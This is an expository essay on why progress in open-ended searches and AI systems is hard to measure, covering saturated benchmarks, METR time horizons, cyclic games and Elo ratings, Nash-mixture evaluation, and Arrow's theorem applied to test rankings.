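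Comparing a process with its shadow, a copy in which selection is random, rules out cases like the drunk's random walk, because a purely random process does no better than its own shadow. The comparison doesn't show improvement, though. The four takeovers in the yeast population would have registered as plenty of activity whether or not the yeast became fitter overall.

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham (2023) doubt that open-endedness should be quantified at all, and would rather study the mechanisms that produce novelty. In *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, they argue that an open-ended system will eventually move beyond the model on which any given measure is based. They analysed long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols copy one another and parasites exploit the copying. General measures were a useful start, but they then had to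 devise specific ones for the innovations they found.

Hughes and colleagues disagree, and think quantification is both possible and important. In their scheme the observer can keep revising her model of the system, which answers part of the objection, but she has to keep scoring its predictions with the same loss. An observer who began watching life on Earth three billion years ago and scored her predictions by the shapes of cells could not have registered birdsong.

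### Replacing the test

Tests of AI systems become less useful in a similar way. Developers measure whether models are improving by giving them a fixed set of problems. Once the best models solve nearly all of them, the scores are no longer informative, and somebody writes a harder set.

AI models took a little over a year to saturate FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best model scored about 5 per cent when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

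The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and the corrected version that Epoch AI published in June 2026 had 43. The correction was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, but the repairs can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original tier had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

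METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure designed to last. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR times people with relevant expertise on the tasks, then finds the task length at which the model's success rate falls to one half. Because the result is in minutes or hours, METR can add longer tasks without changing the unit.

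However, the suite must include tasks that the models fail, or it can't show where the success rate drops. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR's next major update, in November, included more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

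Longer tasks cost more to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Two human attempts at each would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every few months, so do the human hours needed to calibrate the same number of tasks.

AI systems might eventually write the tests themselves, but there is little sign of this so far. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

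### Why a row of exhausted tests is not a scale

Suppose models A, B and C come out a year apart. On the first test, A scores 40 per cent and B scores 98. On the harder test that replaces it, B scores 5 per cent and C scores 95. If both tests measure the same ability, C is better than B and B is better than A. But nobody can say which year brought more progress, because the 58-point gain on one test and the 90-point gain on the other aren't in the same unit. Giving A the new test won't help if A scores zero, since a much weaker model would also score zero.

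Progress is hard to measure even on a single test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares test scores with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has found a measure of AI capability on which one unit is always the same amount of improvement. A higher score is still some evidence that a model is better. According to *General capability*, scores roughly preserve the order of models but may not preserve the distances between them.

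A test that only ranks models can't show whether progress is speeding up. If a model family scores 10, 20 and 40 in successive years, its yearly gain doubles from 10 points to 20. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains are equal. Converting each score x to 100 − 100/x gives 90, 95 and 97.5, so the gain halves. All three scales rank the models in the same order.

Time horizons measure AI progress by how long tasks take humans, but an extra hour of human work doesn't always add the same difficulty for an AI system. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

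The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time. It also kept time as the yardstick, so it doesn't address Fithian's point.

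Researchers can try to link different tests through models that have taken more than one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests in this way, and Anthropic has its own version. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express, 2026) says that a METR report from November 2026 used Anthropic's index to estimate that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical uncertainty in the index's growth, but not the possibility that a point represents more progress at one level of the index than at another. Averaging over tests also raises other problems.

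A replacement test may also measure a different ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, mainly covering programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, shows no speed-up, though it has only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models. Developers train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so models may improve faster on these tasks than on others.

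Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ widely in how hard they are for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's definition, that would be a horizon of roughly two to four hours, at a time when the best models' horizons were too long for METR's own suite to measure reliably. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI systems can do in practice. OpenAI's and METR's tasks differ in many ways besides realism, so the gap between the two horizons doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

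Even with a perfect series of tests, someone would have to decide what the next one should measure. AI developers can do this because they know roughly what they want from the next model, so they do have a goal, though they keep revising it. Nobody made that decision for evolution. Without a goal, it is still possible to keep old designs in an archive and test new ones directly against them, as the yeast researchers did with the ancestor. These contests don't require a common scale, but their results may not produce a consistent ranking.

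## Is there a best design when designs are judged against each other?

A search without a fixed target can look for its strongest designs by having them play each other, as a chess club can with its members. In some games, the results between pairs show how strong each design is overall, but in others they don't.

### Ratings and cycles

In the notation of Balduzzi and colleagues, φ(v, w) is player v's payoff against player w. One way to calculate it is to take the probability that v wins and subtract one half, so a player who wins 80 per cent of the time has a payoff of 0.3. Whatever one side gains, the other loses:

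φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

Mathematicians call such a function antisymmetric. In a transitive game, every player has a rating f, and the payoff to v against w is f(v) − f(w). In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each player's payoffs against all players average zero, so wins against some exactly offset losses to others.

Most games are a mixture. Suppose that among three chess programs, A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. As margins above 50 per cent, these win rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

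| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.067 |
| B | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.067 |

The averages, which include each program's tie with itself, rank A first, B second and C last. Yet C beats A.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Here, the differences between the designs' averages give the transitive game, in which A beats B by 0.067, B beats C by 0.067, and A beats C by 0.133. Subtracting these margins from the actual results leaves the cyclic game, a form of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 0.233.

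The same method works for any number of players. Every win is another player's loss, so the ratings average zero across all players. Subtracting f(v) − f(w) from v's result against each player w therefore lowers v's average by f(v), which was v's original average. The remaining results average zero for every player, as the definition of a cyclic game requires.

A game can have a large cyclic part and still have a best player. If A beat C by 0.1 instead of losing by 0.1, the cyclic part would be 0.167, but A would beat both other players. The results form a cycle only if the cyclic part is larger than the rating difference between at least one pair of players. In the original example, C beats A because the cyclic part, 0.233, is larger than A's rating advantage of 0.133.

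### How self-play can win every step and get nowhere

Suppose self-play starts from C and the required margin ε is 0.05. It finds B, then A, then C again. The three new designs won their contests by a total of 0.7, but the search is back where it started. Someone who kept only the current version and the latest result would see only improvements.

With ε at 0.2, the search would stop at A, because C's win over A is too narrow to count. A margin won't stop every cycle, since the wins in a cycle can all be large. A strict margin also rejects small but real improvements.

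In the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as a test case, the players are points on a disc, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

where the subscripts mark a point's two coordinates. Player v beats w if w is less than half a turn anticlockwise from v. The current player therefore always loses to one slightly further clockwise, and self-play can circle the disc forever. Points near the edge win and lose by more than points near the centre, and the centre itself ties with everyone.

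Each step in the disc game is a local improvement because the successor beats its predecessor. Self-play relies on the assumption that local improvements add up to a global one, so that the successor also beats earlier designs. This is true in a transitive game, but in the disc game the steps can lead back to the starting design, so no score can rise at every step.

### What an Elo rating assumes

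Chess federations rate players with a system devised by Arpad Elo, and AI developers have adopted it to compare programs. It predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

P(v beats w) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r_w − r_v)/400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and odds multiply as leads add. If one player has odds of 4 to 1 against a second, who has odds of 4 to 1 against a third, the first must have odds of 16 to 1 against the third. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if this rule holds for every three players.

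In the example, the odds are 4 to 1 that A beats B, and the same that B beats C. Under Elo's rule, A should then beat C 94 per cent of the time, but it wins only 40 per cent. If each pair plays the same number of games, the fitted Elo ratings are about 47 points for A, zero for B and −47 for C. These ratings match each program's total wins, but they predict that A beats C 63 per cent of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies get the same rating, so Elo gives paper a 50 per cent chance against rock, though paper always wins.

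Real programs have produced such cycles too. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* examines the results of games among seven variants of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. One variant used a network that estimates who is winning, and another used a network that suggests moves. The first won 70 per cent of its games against the second, the second won every game against Zen, and Zen won 60 per cent of its games against the first. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

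An extended rating system correctly identified the favourite in all three matchups. It adds two numbers per player to describe the player's place in a cycle, and fitting three numbers instead of one should improve predictions somewhat. The extended ratings predict who will win, but they don't show which of the three programs is best.

### What a copy does to the ranking

An average also depends on who else is in the tournament. If someone enters a second copy of C, the total margins become 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.2 for each C. B overtakes A, although neither program has changed, because B's win over C and A's loss to C now count twice. Copies can inflate Elo ratings in the same way. The split into a transitive and a cyclic part also depends on which players are present, because it uses averages over them.

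*Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes a way of judging programs that isn't affected by adding copies of one. It is based on a game in which two people each secretly choose a program to play for them. If one program beats all the others, both people should choose it. Otherwise, anyone who always chooses the same program will lose to an opponent who has noticed, so it is safer to choose at random, with weights that no single program beats on average. Such a weighting is called a Nash mixture.

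For A, B and C, the weights are 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. Against A, this mixture loses by 0.3 when it uses B (1/7 of the time) and wins by 0.1 when it uses C (3/7 of the time), so it breaks even on average. It also breaks even against B and C. Each program's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the worst average but gets as much weight as A because it is the only program that beats A.

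When a second copy of C is added, A keeps 3/7 and B keeps 1/7, while the two copies split C's weight, 3/14 each. Any other split would also give an unbeatable mixture, so the method uses the most even one. It then scores each program by its average result against the mixture. In the example all of them score zero, with or without the extra copy, so the method ranks them equally.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes the method as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries from voting theory, extended to margins of any size. A lottery makes sense for voters when majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but it is less satisfying for someone who has to choose one chess program.

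A small change in a win rate can also make the scores jump. Suppose C's win rate against A falls from 60 per cent to just over 50. The weights on A, B and C approach 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and every program still scores zero. Once C's win rate drops below 50 per cent, A beats everyone and gets all the weight, and B's score falls from 0 to −0.3. Since people estimate win rates from a limited number of games, a few games between A and C could determine B's score.

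### Copied questions and language models

Most people compare language models by their answers to prompts, the questions and instructions that users type in. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users submit prompts, and each model gets an Elo score based on how its answers compare with other models' answers. Common kinds of prompt have more influence on the scores, as an opponent would if it were entered several times.

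In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 17 models' answers to a standard set of 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model did badly. After 250 copies, the model had fallen considerably in the Elo ranking. Under equilibrium-based ratings, which extend the Nash mixture to a game between two models and a prompt, it stayed first even after 500.

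Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the judge, ranked first, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. That makes the ranking unreliable, but it doesn't explain why one method's ranking changed and the other's didn't, because both used the same judgements. The guarantee applies only to exact copies, although the equilibrium rankings were also fairly stable with near copies.

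A rating that developers try to raise can also affect what they build. Liu and colleagues simulated a series of models with several skills, in which each new model had to get the highest rating so far. When the rating was Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the initial prompts happened to favour. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models made the specialisation worse. Equilibrium ratings kept the models' skills more varied. The simulation assumes that developers care only about the rating, so it shows how a rating can influence development but not how strongly.

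Ignoring copies isn't obviously right when the copies come from users. If a thousand people ask for help with spreadsheets, a method that treats their requests as one prompt discards how many people want that help. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method that ignores copied tasks cannot give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues accept that voting theory doesn't discount repeated votes, but argue that an open website needs protection from redundant prompts. The two sides seem to want different things from a rating. A company choosing a model for its staff should count their requests as often as they occur, whereas a developer looking for gaps in a model's abilities has more reason to ignore repetition.

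### Progress without a best player

If no single program is best, one can still compare collections of programs. In their 2019 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues define the relative performance of a collection P against a collection Q. The owner of each chooses how often to send each program, and both choose as well as possible. P's performance is its average payoff:

v(P, Q) = sum over all pairs (i, j) of pᵢ × φ(i, j) × qⱼ

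Here pᵢ is how often P's owner sends program i, and qⱼ is how often Q's owner sends program j.

Suppose the opponent owns A, B and C:

| Own collection | Best weights | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| A | A always | −0.1 |
| A and B | 6/7, 1/7 | −0.043 |
| A, B and C | 3/7, 1/7, 3/7 | 0 |

Someone who owns only A loses by 0.1, because the opponent plays C every time. Adding B helps even though A beats B, because the opponent can no longer play C without risk. Adding C as well makes the two sides even. An owner can always choose not to use a new program, so a larger collection never does worse than a smaller one it contains, whoever the opponent is. A search can therefore steadily improve a collection, even in a game where a search over single programs would only cycle.

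Adding a second copy of A doesn't improve the collection, and neither does adding a program whose results match some mixture of the programs already there. Balduzzi and colleagues use the word gamescape for the set of results that a collection can produce by mixing its members. They propose that learning should aim to expand the gamescape rather than find the best player.

This measure of progress is rather undemanding. A search that never discards anything can't get worse by it, so the absence of a decline isn't evidence of improvement. The measure also assumes a perfect opponent. Suppose paper beats rock 55 per cent of the time in one collection and every time in another, and the other pairings follow the same pattern. The two collections tie, because both owners can avoid losing on average by choosing equally among rock, paper and scissors, but the second does much better against an opponent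 who always plays rock. A collection that already contains an unbeatable mixture may therefore still have a lot of room to improve.

### The Blotto and Lotto experiments

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the idea on two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The division (1, 5, 4) beats (5, 4, 1), which beats (4, 1, 5), which beats (1, 5, 4). In the other game, a version of Lotto, players place servers on a map to attract nine customers, who mostly go to the closest servers.

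They compared four ways to choose training opponents:

- self-play, which uses the latest player
- an even mixture of all players so far
- the Nash mixture of the players so far
- the rectified Nash mixture, in which each player with weight in the Nash mixture trains only against the players it beats or ties with

Training players only against opponents they don't lose to builds on their strengths, which pushes their strategies further apart and expands the gamescape. If every player worked on its weaknesses instead, the strategies would become more alike. Rock, for example, becomes more like scissors when it trains against paper.

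Under the same training budget, the rectified mixture did best in both games. The even and Nash mixtures did about equally well, and self-play did worst. But self-play normally produces one player, while the other methods produce a collection. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every player self-play had produced, it still came last in Lotto, but by less, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed the even and Nash mixtures. Some of self-play's disadvantage evidently came from discarding its old versions, which an archive can fix without any change to the training.

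The budget covered only the training of new players, not the games needed to compare all the players with each other. The number of these games grows with the square of the number of players. They took little compute in the experiments but would take a lot for large collections of compute-intensive models.

Later work found cases in which ignoring weaknesses fails. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the others by 0.4, where an ordinary win counts as 1. Rock trains against scissors, and the best reply to scissors is still rock, which wins by 1 rather than 0.4. The same goes for paper and scissors, so the search stops without finding the fourth strategy. The paper also reports that developers of AI players for the video game StarCraft gained more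 from fixing weaknesses than from building on strengths. Its own method rewards players for behaving differently from the rest of the collection. In the games tested, the resulting collections were at least as hard to exploit as those produced by earlier methods.

All of these methods judge players using only results from the players tested so far. Somebody who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems inferior to another may always be part of a cycle whose other members haven't been seen yet. In the game with four strategies, someone who had seen only rock, paper and scissors would make the opposite mistake and conclude that nothing is best. A finite set of results can show that a cycle exists among the players tested, but it can't rule out a cycle that includes untested players, or an untested player who beats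 everybody.

### How cyclic are real games?

Real games contain enormous cycles, but strong players may rarely meet them. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof uses strategies that nobody plays and that Czarnecki and colleagues don't expect anyone to play. Each player begins by placing stones that spell out an identification number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that lists the winner for each pair, and the other player gives up. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle.

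"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" suggests that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in a cycle. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone.

To measure the width, the researchers generated about 1,000 computer players for a typical game and found the Nash mixture. The players with weight in that mixture formed the first cluster. The researchers removed them, found the Nash mixture of the rest, and repeated this until no players were left. A large cluster means that an unbeatable mixture at that level needs many players. In the nine real games they studied, the clusters were largest at middling skill, but the strongest cluster of Go players on a three-by-three board still contained several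 styles of play.

Games between people show the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that cycles were most common among online players rated between 1300 and 1700. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) analysed over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found cycles most common at middling ratings. They found cycles between successive versions of a program trained by self-play, too. They trained their own program against a Nash mixture of earlier versions. An opponent trained specifically to beat it won 8.41 per cent of the time, compared with 25.53 per cent for an opponent trained to beat a standard self-play program.

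The shape matters for training because a large enough collection can cover every style at a given level. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a few weak players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest player that beat the collection on average. Small collections kept cycling, but above a critical size, which differed between games, almost all runs reached the strongest player. No size was enough in the disc game, while a single player was enough in a purely transitive game, as in ordinary self-play.

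Cycles may not always fade as designs improve. The computer players were only a sample, and their makers controlled skill mainly by how far each player searched ahead. A highly rated design can also lose to a weak one, as strong Go programs have lost to simple strategies. And people keep playing a game partly because they get better with practice, so the games that last tend to have a strong transitive part. Colonel Blotto wasn't selected this way, and its clusters keep growing as play improves. Contests between AI systems in trade or computer security don't depend on people enjoying them, so they could resemble either kind of game.

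### Making each successor beat all its predecessors

A search can guard against cycles by testing each successor against the whole archive of earlier champions. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in place of ordinary self-play. The name refers to the biological hypothesis that organisms must keep evolving just to hold their own against others that are also evolving. The paper uses Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and compete to make each other crash. In each round, a language model proposes changes to warriors, and MAP-Elites keeps the best of each kind. The round's champion is the warrior that does best in a simulation containing all the earlier champions.

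After a single round against one opponent, the method produced specialists. Together they beat or tied with 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but a typical one beat only about 28 per cent of them. With more rounds, individual warriors did increasingly well against the human ones. The search never trained on the human warriors, so they served much like an anchor, and the rising scores against them are better evidence of progress than wins over predecessors would have been.

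The figure of 283 is higher than anyone could expect to achieve in play, because it counts a win or a tie for the collection whenever at least one member manages it. To match it, the owner would have to know the opponent before choosing a warrior, whereas a player using a Nash mixture has to commit to the mixture before knowing the opponent. The gap between 283 and 28 per cent therefore exaggerates how much better the collection is than its members.

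A warrior can do best against all its predecessors combined without beating each of them, so the method discourages cycles but doesn't rule them out. Kumar and colleagues note that each new warrior changes the test less than the one before. The tenth champion is one of ten opponents, while the thousandth is one of a thousand. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike. A search that keeps all its past opponents therefore becomes more like one with a fixed target, which makes its progress easier to trust but puts less pressure on it to produce anything new.

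### When does evolution optimise anything?

Biologists face the same problem when they ask whether natural selection maximises some quantity. In *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) worked out the conditions under which it does. In their model, an organism's success depends on its own traits and on its environment, which includes food, predators and everything else outside the organism. The types already present shape that environment, for instance by eating the food. A new type spreads if it can grow in the conditions they have created.

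Suppose that only the amount of food matters, and that more food helps every type. Each type then has a break-even food level, at which births balance deaths. A population of type x eats the food down to x's break-even level, where it stays. A few individuals of type y can then multiply only if y's break-even level is lower. The break-even level therefore falls whenever one type replaces another, so it can serve as a rating, with lower being better, and replacements can't form a cycle.

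Metz, Mylius and Diekmann show that selection optimises a quantity only when, as in the food example, the environment affects growth as if it were a single number, and a change in that number helps all types or harms them all. Even then, what selection optimises isn't necessarily good for the population. In the food example, the winner is the type that can survive on the least food, and it leaves less food behind than any of its rivals would have.

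Optimisation is still possible when a type's success depends on other types, as y's success in the example depends on how much x eats. Problems arise when types affect each other in more than one way, as they usually do. Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* make a toxin that kills sensitive strains. Making toxin slows growth, so resistant strains outgrow the toxin-makers. Resistance also slows growth, so sensitive strains outgrow the resistant ones. Each strain therefore creates conditions that favour the next, in a cycle. The strains affect each other through both the toxin and competition for food, and no single number captures both effects.

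The yeast population whose final clone lost to its ancestor can't have met the condition either. If a single quantity had risen with each takeover, the final clone would have won.

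## Can designs that are good at different things be ranked?

Opponents can be hard to rank because A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Designs that never compete can also be hard to rank if they are good at different things. For example, one car may be faster and another safer, or one language model may write better proofs while another makes fewer translation mistakes. One design may be better overall without anyone having worked out which, or the question of which is better may be incomplete.

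### Better as what?

The philosopher Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), compares the phrases "red car" and "good car". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a sharp-eyed but colour-blind friend tells you it is a car, you can conclude that it is a red car. You can't work out that something is a good car in this way, by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car. "Good" works more like "big", since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach concludes that nothing is just good or bad, only a good or bad something, and that words like "thing" and "event" are too empty to set a standard. Judith Jarvis Thomson later defended a similar view. If they are right, one thing can be better than another only as a certain kind of thing, or in some respect.

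"A better design" sets almost as little of a standard as "a better thing". "A better design for a nail factory" does set one, because people know what nail factories are for. Geach similarly says that someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't really know what "a good hygrometer" means. "A better mind" is somewhere in between. People can list things that minds do, such as remembering, planning and understanding other people, but a mind in general isn't for anything in the way that a hygrometer is for measuring humidity. A builder can supply a purpose, so that "a better mind" means something like "a better research assistant", but evolution had no purpose to supply.

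According to *Is anything just plain good?* (2015), critics have converged on the reply that such arguments show how people commonly use "good", but not that the word makes no sense on its own. For example, many people would say that a world with less suffering is better, without adding "as a world". This dispute matters a great deal in ethics but less for comparing designs, because a test score only measures how well a design does something in particular. Naming the kind of thing being compared rarely settles which one is better. A good car, for example, has to be fast, safe and cheap to run, and one car may be faster while another is safer.

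### When one design is at least as good at everything

One design Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every agreed criterion and better on at least one. Nobody has to decide which criteria matter most to make this comparison. Dominance also can't be circular, because if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C.

But dominance leaves many pairs unranked. If scores on different criteria were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two designs would dominate the other half the time with two criteria, but only one time in 512 with ten. Scores on real criteria usually rise together to some extent, so dominance is more common than that, but adding criteria still makes it rarer.

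A search can also go wrong if it accepts any new design that the current one doesn't dominate. Suppose it starts with a design that scores 30 for speed and 30 for accuracy, moves to one that scores 40 and 10, and then to one that scores 20 and 20. Each new design is better than its predecessor on one criterion, but the last is worse than the first on both. Comparing each new design with the whole archive would have revealed this.

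### What an average assumes

Most tests of AI systems avoid unranked pairs by averaging scores. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) say in *Vote'n'Rank* that benchmarks generally follow "unspoken utilitarian principles", because they rank systems by mean score, much as a utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare.

Suppose design P scores 10 and 40 on two tests, and design Q scores 20 and 25. Then someone decides to mark the second test out of 50 instead of 100:

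| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean | Test 2, halved | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Q | 20 | 25 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 16.25 |

The change moved Q ahead of P, although neither design has changed. The mean counts a point on one test the same as a point on the other. P's 15-point lead on the second test originally outweighed Q's 10-point lead on the first, but the change reduced P's lead to 7.5 points, less than Q's.

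Instead of changing the scale, one can change the weights. If the first test gets a share w of the total weight and the second gets the rest, P leads when

10w + 40(1 − w) > 20w + 25(1 − w)

which is true when w is below 0.6. Halving the second scale has the same effect on the order as raising the first test's share from one half to two thirds.

The scale can still be arbitrary when both scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, because a point can be much easier to gain on one test than on the other. An average then rewards progress on the easier test more. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) makes this point and shows that the problem affects real rankings. Replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones narrows the gaps between models without changing their order on that test. When Zhang and Hardt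 did this to several tests in a popular collection, the overall order of the top models changed.

### Tests as voters

A ranking can avoid scales altogether by using only the order in which each test places the designs. Zhang and Hardt compare this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. In one of their examples, nine tests rank three models, here called X, Y and Z:

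| Number of tests | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y |

If we compare the designs in pairs and the one that wins more tests ranks higher, X beats Y by 6 tests to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4. These results form a cycle, even though each test ranks the three designs in a consistent order. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

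Another method is to count each model's wins over the others across all nine tests. X and Y then tie with 10 wins each, and Z has 7. Suppose a fourth model, W, does worse than Y on every test but beats X on three. Y gains nine wins and X gains six, so Y leads X by 19 to 16. Adding W breaks the tie between X and Y, even though nobody would choose W over Y.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such trouble is unavoidable. He set four conditions for a rule that combines several rankings into one. Applied to tests, they are:

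- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of test rankings.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every test places A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No single test decides the overall order every time it places one design above another.

With three or more designs, no rule that always produces a consistent ranking can meet all four conditions. Majority voting meets them but sometimes fails to produce a consistent ranking. Counting wins always produces one but breaks the independence condition, as W's entry shows. That condition requires the rule to rank each pair separately, so the results for different pairs may be inconsistent with each other. Copying one test's ranking would prevent this, but it would break the condition that no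 test be a dictator.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both problems in results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. On a majority of these measures, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. In a history subject, the researchers averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and length. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

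They searched for combinations of models and measures that produced cycles or changes of order, and found cycles in 51 subjects and changes of order in 44. These figures show that the problems are easy to find, but not that most published rankings have them. The models are all old, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Zhang and Hardt measured how far such changes could reorder the models in 18 collections of tests. The more the tests in a collection disagreed with each other, the more an irrelevant change could alter the ranking. The most stable collection would be a single test repeated, which would defeat the purpose of a collection. Their measure is based on the most damaging changes, so ordinary changes may do less harm.

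### What extra information gets around the theorem

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many reasonable ways to weigh these criteria against each other. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) applies Arrow's theorem to scientific theories by treating each criterion as a voter. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theories too, Kuhn was too optimistic, because there is no acceptable rule for combining the criteria.

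Okasha's preferred way to escape Arrow's theorem comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who noticed that Arrow's rule uses only the order in which each test ranks the designs. It doesn't use the size of the gaps between designs, or any comparison between a gap on one test and a gap on another. Adding only the size of the gaps on each test isn't enough to escape the theorem. Somebody might know that each extra point on P and Q's second test is the same amount of improvement, and still not know how many of those points are worth one point on the first. Escaping the theorem requires some way to compare the tests with each other.

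Comparing percentages is sometimes enough to rank designs. If each score has a real zero and can't be negative, we can say that Q scores 100 per cent more than P on the first test, while P scores 60 per cent more than Q on the second. One rule that uses these percentages is to multiply each design's scores. P gets 10 × 40 = 400 and Q gets 20 × 25 = 500, so Q ranks higher. Halving every score on the second test halves both products, so Q still ranks higher.

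Comparing products only makes sense if zero is a meaningful starting point, though. If each test has 100 questions, we could just as well count mistakes, where fewer is better. P makes 90 and 60, and Q makes 80 and 75, so the products are now 5,400 and 6,000, and P leads. A score of zero isn't always a natural starting point either, since anyone who guesses on a test with four options per question will get about 25 per cent.

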